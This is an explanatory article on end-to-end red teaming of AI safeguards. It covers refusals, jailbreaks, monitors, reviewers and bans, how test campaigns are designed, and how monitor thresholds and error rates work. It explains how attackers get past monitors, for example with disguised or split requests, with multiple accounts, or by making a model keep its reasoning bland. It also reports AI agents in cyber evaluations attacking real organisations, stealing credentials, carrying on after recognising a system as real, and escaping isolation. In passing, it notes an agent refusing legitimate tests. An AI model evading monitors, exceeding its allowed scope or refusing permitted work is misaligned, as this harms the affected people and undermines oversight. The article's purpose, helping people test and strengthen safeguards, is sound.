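# End-to-end red teaming of AI safeguards, from simulated attack to human review

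## What an end-to-end test of AI safeguards is

In end-to-end red teaming, testers act as real adversaries would to find out whether a deployed AI system and all its safeguards, working together, would stop someone trying hard to get past them. The systems are mostly chatbots and software agents built on large language models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer to the public. A model that can help a student with immunology can also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon, so the companies add safeguards, meaning any measures that keep users from getting harmful help. These include the model's training, separate programs that check its conversations, and employees who can close an account.

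OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes the practice clearly. The company expected its upcoming models to be able to help people with only basic training create biological threats. It had engaged several teams of expert red teamers to try to get past all of its defences, "just like a determined and well-resourced adversary might".

A simulated attack succeeds only if it gets past all the safeguards. A tester who gets the model to produce a dangerous answer has still failed if another program blocks the answer before it reaches the screen, or if a reviewer closes the account that afternoon. Determined adversaries keep trying after a refusal by rewording the question, waiting a day, or paying for a second account.

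Such testers are hard to find in biology. Most people who are good at breaking AI safeguards cannot judge whether an answer about virology is dangerous, and most biologists have no practice breaking them. OpenAI worked with both groups and paired them in teams for its most sophisticated tests.

### The layers a request meets

Suppose a man with two years of college biology, a chatbot subscription and a few free weeks wants to make a toxin. He first asks for instructions outright, and the model refuses. This is called trained refusal, because the developer has trained the model to turn down plainly harmful requests. Many biology questions are dual-use, meaning that both honest researchers and would-be poisoners ask them. OpenAI trains its models to answer these by explaining the general science and leaving out step-by-step instructions. So when the man disguises his question as coursework,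 he gets only a general explanation.

He then looks for a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should withhold. If he finds one and the model starts to write something he could use, he next has to get past the monitor, an automated system that checks exchanges for misuse. The monitor is usually a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a second language model. OpenAI runs monitors on every product that uses its most advanced models, and they block the response when an exchange looks unsafe.

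The block also produces a flag, which signals that the exchange or the account may involve misuse and starts an automated review. If that review is inconclusive, the case goes to a human reviewer. Passing a case to a more expensive or more authoritative judge is called escalation. The reviewer has to work out whether the man is a student, a scientist or someone dangerous, often from little more than what he has typed.

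The last step is enforcement. In 2025 OpenAI listed suspension of the account and, in egregious cases, a report to the police. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, adds milder measures: extra monitoring of the account, stricter blocking, or loss of access to the most advanced biology and cybersecurity functions. The man can still open a new account under another name. Unless the company can connect the two accounts, he starts with a clean record and a better idea of what gets blocked.

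OpenAI had already used early versions of this arrangement with models it judged to be below the danger level, such as o3, and wrote that doing so had helped "work out the kinks in our human review workflows". Such faults are in queues, instructions and staffing, so a test of the model alone would not find them.

### How it differs from other tests

Most of the safety figures that developers publish come from narrower tests. The Astra card contains several kinds, and they answer different questions.

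A capability evaluation measures what a model can do without safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra's biology skills with OpenAI's production classifiers switched off. For some tasks it also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals. Astra scored 57.8% on the questions it did not refuse in a test called VCT, the highest score SecureBio had seen on that test. The score helps estimate how much harm a user could do if the safeguards failed, but not whether they would fail.

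A prompt benchmark measures how often the model alone refuses or otherwise responds safely to a fixed list of requests. Astra's safety score was 0.998 out of 1 on biology requests that OpenAI classes as severe, and 0.970 on dual-use requests. OpenAI runs its prompt benchmarks without the monitors it uses in production, and says its jailbreak benchmarks measure only one layer of the defence.

Developers also test single safeguards in isolation. OpenAI tested its misuse monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in use. This kind of test measures how well the monitor flags misuse, but not whether or how anyone acts on the flags.

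An end-to-end test examines how the parts of the system work together. Parts of OpenAI's red teaming of Astra come close. Its automated attacks targeted the model and its safeguards together, and four outside firms attacked the same combination. The firms used a special testing interface that showed them which stage of the defence had blocked a request, which helps a tester find weak points faster than an ordinary user could. But a tester with such access presumably doesn't risk losing the account, so the exercise provides better evidence about refusals and monitors than about reviewers and bans. When a developer calls a test "end-to-end", it is worth checking how much of the system the test covered.

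A system can stop misuse even when its model scores poorly on a benchmark. Suppose a model refuses only 60% of harmful prompts, and someone trying to make a toxin needs 20 separate useful answers from it over several weeks, because the work is long and can go wrong at many points. Suppose also that the monitor has only a 20% chance of flagging each of those answers, but a reviewer closes the account after any flag. The chance of getting all 20 answers without a flag is then 0.8^20, or about 1.2%.

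This calculation assumes that the monitor catches or misses each answer independently. But a disguise that fools the monitor once may well fool it 20 times in a row, and the attacker's chance of success would then be far higher than 1.2%.

It is at least as easy to construct the reverse case, in which the model does well on a benchmark but the adversary still succeeds. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the prompts in a benchmark. If the adversary tries 200 variations of his request, and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 87%. The monitor may flag dozens of his attempts, but nobody reads the flags until the following week. He may not need a jailbreak at all. In its analysis of cyber threats, OpenAI notes that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole. A benchmark that scores one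 prompt at a time would mark the model's response to each step as correct.

### The case for testing detection and bans

Academic research on red teaming has mostly tested models and their outputs. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers should attack the whole system. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. The paper distinguishes a model (the trained neural network) from a product (an application built on it) and from a system, which is the product in its surroundings, including monitoring, engineering staff and users.

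They argue that a developer needs perfect refusals only where a single harmful answer could cause a catastrophe. Many realistic misuses need the model's cooperation over many turns, and many harmful requests do no great damage immediately, so the developer has time to act after a refusal fails. It can examine whole conversations instead of single messages, and look for users who keep making harmful requests. If a small share of users sends a large share of those requests, banning those users prevents much of the harm, and slow, expensive review is good enough to find them. The developer can also patch a newly discovered jailbreak before many people exploit it.

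These safeguards all depend on detection, so a red team should try to defeat it. Wang and colleagues want testers to attempt a harmful task from start to finish without the monitor noticing, and so learn where the monitor stops working. Considering the whole system also rules out some attacks as unrealistic, such as a method that needs unlimited, undisguised queries when the company bans people for sending them.

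They also warn that a red team's reported failure rate depends on how many unsuccessful attacks it makes, even when the model's weakness is the same. A red team that makes one successful attack and then stops will report a failure rate of 100%. If it also makes 99 unsuccessful attacks, it will report 1%.

Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards separately as well as testing the whole system. One strong safeguard can hide the weakness of another, and two that catch and miss the same things may be no better than one. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers, hoping they will fail on different requests.

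The argument comes from a position paper, which presents the claim that a few users account for most harmful requests only as a hypothetical, without data. Bans also work only as well as the company can recognise returning users, a problem the paper lists for further research. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so the developer has no traffic to monitor and usually no account to close.

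The most important premise is that misuse takes many exchanges. OpenAI relies on this premise too. It worries less about one bad answer slipping past one layer of safeguards because it hypothesizes that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help. The hypothesis seems reasonable for laboratory work, where much of the difficulty lies in troubleshooting, but weaker for cyberattacks, since a single working exploit can do damage the same day.

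### Origins in covert testing

The term "red team" comes from military exercises, in which a red side plays the enemy and a blue side defends. Computer security adopted it for staged break-ins, which also test how the defenders respond. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes a test by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, in which one organisation's security staff isolated all three compromised machines within 20 minutes. The red team had to abandon its route, and the test then resumed on the assumption that an intruder was already inside. The red team still found ways to reach privileged systems.

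The closest forerunner of a test of reviewers and bans is the work of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. In *Investigative Operations*, Kutz (2007), who headed the GAO's investigations unit, explained its methods to a House committee. In his usage, the GAO tells the agency beforehand about a blue team operation but not about a red team operation. For AI systems, the corresponding terms are arranged test, to which the developer has agreed, and covert test, which is run through ordinary accounts without the developer's knowledge. The difference mattered to the committee because there were concerns that managers at the Transportation Security Administration had been warning airport screeners of upcoming tests.

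The GAO's investigators worked from a written plan that senior managers had approved. They forged documents only with equipment and materials that anyone could buy, so that a success would show what a criminal of moderate means could do without inside knowledge. If they found an immediate threat to public safety, they stopped and alerted the police. Afterwards they briefed the agency and suggested remedies.

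One of these operations could serve as a model for end-to-end testing, because it found a failure that a test of the radiation detectors alone would have missed. On 14 December 2005 two teams of investigators drove into the United States, one from Canada and one from Mexico, with radioactive material in the boots of their cars. GAO's *Border Security* (2006) reports that the detectors at both crossings worked properly. Inspectors pulled both cars aside and confirmed the contents with handheld devices. The investigators then showed them a forged bill of lading and a forged licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which they had made with ordinary software from examples on the internet. The inspectors did not question the papers and let both cars through.

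The GAO found similar gaps when it tested purchasing and payment controls. When investigators applied under invented names to buy sensitive military surplus, a Defense Department official noticed that the buyer had no credit history and telephoned to ask why. The investigators satisfied him with a smooth answer and a fake utility bill. In another test, the website for federal disaster aid rejected the investigators' bogus applications, so they applied by telephone and received cheques. Kutz claimed that covert tests gave Congress "irrefutable evidence" of how agencies perform under live conditions. The tests do prove that a gap exists, but a handful of crossings cannot show how often a smuggler would get through. In 2026 the GAO applied the covert method to four commercial chatbots, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reported.

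A 2018 GAO review of American weapon systems found human checks failing for a different reason. Test teams broke into the systems, and the intrusion detectors correctly identified their activity, according to WRAL. But one system "was always 'red'", and warnings were so common that operators no longer reacted to them, as The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) also recounts.

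### Error rates

Three numbers measure how well a check separates harmful from harmless cases. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The table uses invented counts for a monitor that checks 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
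|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The true positive rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. But precision is only 90 out of 1,089, about 8%, so a reviewer opens roughly twelve flagged conversations for each harmful one. Precision is low because misuse is rare, so 1% of the harmless conversations outnumber 90% of the harmful ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 47%. If only 10 of the 100,000 conversations were harmful, precision with the original monitor would fall below 1%, and the reviewers would be in much the same position as the weapons operators.

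Developers can usually catch more harmful requests only by accepting more false alarms. SecureBio tested a safeguarded version of Astra on one set of requests it should refuse and another it should answer. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests (the true positive rate) and 4.7% of the benign ones (the false positive rate). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the harmful requests and 1% of the benign ones, so Astra caught more harmful requests but also refused nearly five times as many benign ones.

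These figures count refusals and blocks, so a false positive here denies a user an answer but takes up no reviewer's time. They also can't be used to estimate precision in everyday use, because SecureBio chose how many harmful and harmless requests to include. To measure that precision, a company has to have people check flags from live traffic.

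## How a simulated adversary campaign is designed

SecureBio's refusal rates for Astra depended on which requests it chose to include. Designing a simulated campaign involves many more such choices. A campaign is a connected series of requests through which one adversary pursues one harmful aim over hours or weeks. Before testing starts, the designers have to name the harm, describe the adversary, choose what the adversary will ask for, set the testers' time and budget, agree on rules, and decide who will judge the answers.

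Developers do not yet share a standard for making these choices. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to tell whether biological safeguards work, and current evaluations mostly examine the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. The nearest thing to a common procedure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models in Britain. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, gives developers five steps:

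1. State the safeguard requirements. The developer turns a rule for users into a claim about its own system. If its policy forbids cyberattacks, for example, the requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. AISI also wants the developer to name the threat actors it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.
2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer lists the measures that stop a user from getting harmful help, those that keep dangerous people out altogether, and those that keep the other measures working over time.
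3. Document evidence of sufficiency. The evidence can include red teaming, fixed sets of test prompts and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of it, or at least check what the developer has gathered.
4. Establish a plan for regular assessment, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the assessment plan are sufficient. The developer writes down its justification and ideally shows it to outsiders who can criticise it.

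A campaign provides evidence for step 3, but steps 1 and 2 determine much of its design because they specify the adversary and what he has to get past. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through all five steps for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The paper, some of whose authors work at AISI, gives the most detailed recipe for a campaign but contains no results from real testers.

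### The harm and the adversary

Microsoft's AI red team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from that work. The first is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. A small model with only basic knowledge of chemistry may not need testing for help with weapons, while a model that summarises patient records needs more careful testing than the same model in a creative writing tool. A team that begins with its favourite attack methods is less likely to find problems that matter in real use.

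The next step is to write an adversary profile, which describes the attacker's aim, skill, time, money and access. Clymer and colleagues use a "novice", someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count an attempt as serious only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The would-be toxin maker with two years of college biology roughly fits this description, and each line of his profile determines part of the test.

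| Attribute | The toxin maker | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make a toxin | Which requests the testers pursue |
| Skill | Two years of college biology | How complete an answer must be to help him |
| Time | A few free weeks | How long the testers keep trying |
| Money | Under $30,000 | What the testers may spend on accounts, tools and hired help |
| Access | A chatbot subscription | Which product the testers attack, with which safeguards |

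The last row is easy to overlook. As GovAI points out, a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms or to different customer groups, so a good result for one deployment is weak evidence about another.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that designers write down how each attribute of the adversary shapes the test before they run it. Otherwise they can run whatever test is convenient and decide afterwards which adversary it represented. The paper also warns that a single tester in a single session may greatly understate what an organised group could do.

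*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic made public in November 2025, in which attackers working for the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Safeguards that stop a novice might not slow a group like this for long. A developer worried about both kinds of attacker needs two adversary profiles and probably two campaigns.

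### Harmful requests and harmless stand-ins

People who understand how the harm could be carried out then break the process into requests. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues describe, each request specifies the information the testers must obtain and leaves the wording to them. The testers can paraphrase the request, split it into parts, or collect pieces of the answer from several conversations. This freedom matters because an innocent-looking question can produce the same information as an openly harmful one.

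The testers may also take the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest. A real poisoner needs every answer that his work depends on, roughly when the work requires it, so the test is harder on the safeguards than he would be. Clymer and colleagues make many of their choices so that any error is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it.

Some harms can be caused in too many ways to list. For malware, the paper suggests choosing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate programming. If testers cannot get help even with those, they probably cannot get it with the rest, though the developer would have to support this inference with experiments or expert judgement.

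A set of dangerous questions with correct answers is dangerous, and so is the transcript of a successful attack. Designers can avoid this problem by using stand-in tasks, which are harmless but need similar knowledge or skill. OpenAI, for example, was preparing laboratory studies in which novices attempt "harmless proxy tasks." No one has to make a pathogen for these studies to estimate uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the AI system than with other sources alone.

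Stand-ins are less suited to testing safeguards. A monitor built to recognise work on dangerous pathogens probably won't flag a question about a harmless microbe, so getting that question through doesn't show that the tester can evade the monitor. The developer can adjust its safeguards to treat the stand-in as forbidden, but then it is testing a slightly different system from the one it sells.

A tester may also find the answer to a harmless question on the internet and submit it as if the model had supplied it. Clymer and colleagues consider three ways of handling this. The most realistic is to keep the answers from testers and penalise every wrong submission, as a real adversary would lose time by acting on bad information. But this stops working once testers learn the answers, which is likely if the campaign runs for months. The safest is to tell testers the answers in advance and ask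 them to get the model to produce them, but ban them from giving the model the text to repeat. That makes the attack easier than in real life, because testers can see where the model has gone wrong. Their main example uses a compromise in which testers don't know the answers but can submit an attempt every five minutes without penalty. Anthropic had used this arrangement in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.

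### Testers, time and accounts

OpenAI pairs attack specialists with biologists, which guards against the mistakes each would make alone. The specialist may report a success when the model's answer would help nobody, and the biologist may give up too early when a model refuses. In a pair, the biologist can spot what an answer lacks and the specialist can try to get the model to provide it. OpenAI also uses the two groups for different purposes, including checking that the tests cover the relevant risks and checking how well the safeguards hold.

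Such a pair is far more capable than the toxin maker. This is an advantage when the profile is a novice, because if two experts fail for a month, a beginner will probably fail too. Clymer and colleagues want every tester to be better at evading safeguards than the novices they represent. A state-sponsored group, however, may have better people than the red team, so the experts' failure wouldn't show that the group would fail.

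Testers also need to be motivated to succeed. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus that rises with the risk they demonstrate, and dropping those who do much worse than the others. Bounty hunters would earn money only for requests they fulfil. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, because a successful attack might delay a product release and lower the value of those shares.

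The testers should have at least the resources in the profile, including a cash budget, other AI models and whatever jailbreaks are circulating online. Deciding how much time to give them is harder. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* points out that people need to warm up before they work at full speed, so a short test can make a model look safer than it is because the testers were still learning. Any exercise that gives a contractor two days to imitate someone with a free month has this problem.

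If the system bans testers whenever it catches them, they spend much of their time opening new accounts, and the developer learns little about the other safeguards. But without any bans, testers can try things that would end a real campaign. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the main test leaves accounts open, but the system tells testers each time it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks to find out how large that penalty should be. If a tester obtains ten answers in 12 hours and triggers three bans, and the other team needs 6 hours on average to open a new account, the developer records the ten answers as taking 30 hours.

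This solution is practical, but it treats a ban only as a delay. The calculation overstates an amateur's chances if a real ban might scare him into giving up, or if a reviewer might link his new account to the old one. It would understate them if he had opened a dozen accounts in advance.

### Rules of engagement and isolation

The rules of engagement define what testers may do and when they must stop. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion column from October 2026, lists the usual terms of a security test: the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials, the conditions for stopping, a duty to notify the client if testers encounter real customer data, and rules for storing and destroying evidence.

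The designers of a campaign against a chatbot also have to decide who at the company knows about it. Reviewers who can recognise the testers' accounts may treat them differently, but if nobody knows, a reviewer could report a tester to the police. A sensible compromise is to give the list of accounts to someone outside the review team, who steps in only when a tester is about to be reported.

The rules also leave testers weaker than some adversaries. For example, contractors can't open accounts with stolen identities, as a criminal could. Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate how much time such illegal methods would save, then adjust the result by that estimate.

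All of these rules assume that the test stays inside its boundaries. That assumption failed in 2026, during tests of AI agents that could attack computer networks on their own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice network to find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had supplied the environment. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

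In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, it attacked the real company instead, in four runs. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued even though its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the system as real. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real machines ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one, but stopped after concluding that the system was real.

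The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed them until late July, when OpenAI disclosed a similar problem and Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two victims Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed either. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

These exercises measured what the models could do, so Anthropic switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring. It claims that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the attacks. The incidents are therefore evidence of how the companies ran their tests, but little evidence of how well Anthropic's deployed safeguards work. Most of the details come from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was still investigating in October, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

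The obvious remedy is to verify that the test environment is isolated. Someone can try to connect to outside systems from the test machine before the model starts running. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet before the tests began and watching the logs live would have helped. A prompt listing the systems in scope would probably have helped too.

A fault in shared test equipment can also affect several companies at once. Irregular later said that its customers' public disclosures all stemmed from the same problem in one test scenario. SC Media's columnist argues that buyers should therefore have a right to learn, even months later, whether their tests used a faulty configuration.

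Isolation makes a simulation less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. AISI had given its agents internet access to imitate an attacker's tools, and in a few runs they took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. By October it could resume most of the paused evaluations. Live monitoring is useful even when the isolation appears sound, because in OpenAI's case the models escaped from a properly isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

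### Judging the answers

Clymer and colleagues propose grading each answer a tester obtains on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the answer the same model would give without safeguards). This gives partial answers some credit and keeps vague ones from counting as full successes.

Oathout and colleagues explain that Scale AI gives each conversation two scores. Graders first judge how harmful the user's request is without seeing the model's response, because a request looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous and less so when it is harmless. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets working code only has to find a target, while one who gets a general explanation also has to write the code.

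The seriousness of a failure depends on both scores. If a user asks for a tool to check their own code for weaknesses and the model provides a working attack scanner, Scale counts a medium failure, but if the user has named a victim, providing the same scanner is a critical failure. The graders ignore cover stories and score a conversation as a whole, so three harmless-looking fragments that add up to a working tool count as the tool. Scale also writes four versions of the same topic at increasing levels of risk, to check that the model becomes more cautious. Refusing the harmless version is also a failure, because most people who ask for security help are defenders, students or developers.

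In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 human-written cyber prompts against six models. A language model judged the responses and counted a violation when a response was both meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model was under 16%, and the two best were under 1%.

These figures compare models, not whole systems. Each prompt was tested alone, so the test couldn't show whether a company would have noticed one account sending repeated attack requests, or what happens when a user returns with a better question after a refusal. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. For an open-weight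 model, though, the 44% may be close to what an attacker would face, since he can run the model on his own computer without a company monitoring his requests.

Scale's use of a language model as judge is another reason for caution. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models judge simple questions well, such as whether a text contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science. In several operations, Microsoft had to bring in subject experts to assess answers that neither the red team nor a language model could evaluate.

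### Human testers and automated attackers

Human experts are expensive and can hold only so many conversations in a day. An automated attacker uses one language model to write attacks on another, read the replies and try again. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that does nearly all of this work. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them, scores the results and writes the report. The paper's authors work at Dreadnode, the security company that built the agent.

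The paper describes a test on Llama Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. Starting from 68 harmful or discriminatory goals, the agent carried out 674 attacks in about three hours. These involved 7,727 separate trials, or more than 11 per attack. The operator wrote no code. The paper reports a success rate of about 85%.

That figure counts some refusals as successes. It corresponds to 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, but the same results list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The model therefore complied, even in part, with only 421 attacks, so at least 152 of the findings must have been refusals. The lowest severity class also contains 152 findings. If only full jailbreaks count, the success rate was 59.5%.

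Even the lower figure depends on an automated judge, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 served as both attacker and judge. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that a result on a mid-size model from 2025 is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The agent also sometimes refuses to run a test because its underlying model misclassifies the test as a real attack. This is most likely in sensitive areas such as biological weapons, where testing matters most. The study also tested a model without human reviewers reading flags or an attacker account that could be banned.

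Dreadnode hasn't compared its agent with expert human testers. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of attack with little precedent. A multi-week campaign against reviewers and bans requires much of this, because the adversary has to maintain a plausible story and decide when to back off. Automated attackers are better suited to finding which of several thousand phrasings get past a refusal.

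Microsoft combines automated and manual testing. Its team built an automated tool, PyRIT, when there were too many products to test by hand. PyRIT lets the team cover more kinds of attack and repeat each one, which helps because a model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. People still decide which risks matter, combine weaknesses in different parts of a system, and judge specialised answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and recommend trying them first, since real attackers do. Automation makes sorting the results a large part of the job. The Dreadnode agent labelled 232 findings as critical in an afternoon, and a person still has to work out which are real.

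Automation helps most with the regular reassessment that AISI's fourth principle requires. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep attacking for as long as the product is on the market, spending months on a single search if necessary. Once the estimated risk is on course to pass its limit, they would give the developer one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. They chose that deadline arbitrarily, and it might be short enough to stop a poisoner who needs many weeks of help, but they concede they have no solution for attacks that need only a few requests and a few days.

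## How automated monitors intercept a single exchange

An attack that needs only a few requests may be over before a reviewer opens the case. To prevent it, a monitor has to act within a single exchange, meaning the user's message and everything the system does in reply.

### What a monitor reads, and when

In one exchange, a modern assistant receives the user's message, writes out its reasoning (the chain of thought), sends calls to tools such as a web browser, and writes an answer. A monitor can read any of this text. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse the web and run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent's monitor scanned user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers in all traffic.

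Checking the user's message before the model starts can save the compute needed to write an answer, but a disguised request may look innocent. The answer is usually better evidence because it is what the user would get. Tool calls also need checking because an agent can do harm, such as ordering a chemical, before it writes any answer.

A model's reasoning can reveal how it has understood a disguised request. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation that spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent, considered a monitor that reads the reasoning more robust than one that reads only the final output. But it warned that the agent relied so heavily on this kind of monitoring that the monitoring could be a single point of failure.

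Reasoning may also be getting less reliable as evidence. OpenAI tests whether its models can follow instructions about how to write their chain of thought, and reports that in medium-length reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases and Astra in 60.9%. These results suggest that an attacker might be able to persuade a model to keep its reasoning bland, but OpenAI's test did not involve users trying to do this.

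Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so the timing of a check also matters. A monitor that waits for the complete answer has the most evidence, but the system must hold the text back until the check finishes. A monitor that runs alongside the model causes no delay but may act too late. OpenAI accepts this risk with a separate Astra monitor that checks whether the model itself is going beyond the user's instructions. That monitor can pause or end a conversation, but harmful actions can happen first.

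Blocking dangerous instructions late does little good, since the user can copy whatever has already appeared on the screen. In ChatGPT agent, forbidden biological information could appear briefly in a summary of the reasoning or in the display of the agent's actions, even when the monitor blocked the final answer. OpenAI judged the danger limited because it did not expect these fragments to be detailed enough to cause harm.

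With Astra, OpenAI pauses an answer partway through if a classifier finds signs that the model may be about to write something harmful. Another check examines the content during the pause. An honest user might notice only a short delay before the text continues. If the check confirms the danger, someone trying to make a toxin gets no more of the answer.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier turns the text into a score, often the probability that the exchange is harmful. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system acts on any exchange that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also stops more harmless ones.

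A developer can set the threshold by deciding how much the classifier must catch. OpenAI required the classifier that picks out biology in ChatGPT agent's traffic to find at least 95% of it, and accepted the resulting false alarms. Anthropic usually decides first how many harmless users it is willing to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. OpenAI's approach suits a check whose false alarms only waste computing time, but Anthropic's is a better fit when a false alarm would deny a customer an answer.

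A reasoning model can judge an exchange by sorting it into the categories of a written policy. OpenAI's policy for biology has three main ones:

- *Biological weaponization* covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- *High-risk dual use* covers help that would meaningfully advance someone's efforts to design, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
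- *Low-risk dual use* covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

The category determines whether the user may see the answer.

### A cheap filter before an expensive judge

In ChatGPT agent, a small, fast topic filter first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning monitor assigns the category. Running a reasoning model on every exchange would take a lot of compute, and most exchanges have nothing to do with biology.

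Suppose the filter costs c1 per exchange, the reasoning monitor costs c2, and the filter passes on a share f of the traffic. The average cost per exchange is then:

c1 + f × c2

Suppose the filter uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the reasoning monitor uses 50, and the filter forwards 1% of exchanges to the monitor. The average is then 1.5 units per exchange, compared with 50 if every exchange went to the reasoning monitor. If the filter forwards 10%, the average rises to 6. The saving depends on the dangerous topic being rare, so the filter would save very little on a product for biologists, who would raise the topic often.

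The system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. Its error rates are therefore:

True positive rate = TPR1 × TPR2

False positive rate = FPR1 × FPR2

TPR1 and FPR1 are the filter's rates. TPR2 and FPR2 are the reasoning monitor's, measured only on exchanges that the filter has passed on.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful. The filter passes 96% of the harmful conversations and 3% of the harmless ones to the reasoning monitor, which flags 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. Together they catch about 86 harmful conversations and wrongly block about 60 harmless ones. Precision is 59%, compared with 8% for a single monitor that catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. At the prices above, the average cost is about 2.5 units per conversation.

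The disadvantage is that the reasoning monitor cannot catch what the filter misses, so OpenAI set the filter to send the monitor too much rather than too little.

In OpenAI's tests, the filter found 96.0% of biology-related content with a precision of 73.7%. About a quarter of what it passed on was unrelated to biology, but this wasted only computing time. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in its own test with a precision of 64.7%, so about a third of its flags were wrong.

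The product of 96.0% and 83.8%, which is 80.4%, is not a good estimate of how much dangerous content the system catches, because OpenAI tested the two stages on different samples. It tested the filter on a sample resembling everyday traffic and counted harmless biology as content the filter should find. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor would probably do better on ordinary misuse and might do worse against a new jailbreak. To get a valid estimate by multiplying, OpenAI would have to send the same harmful exchanges through both stages.

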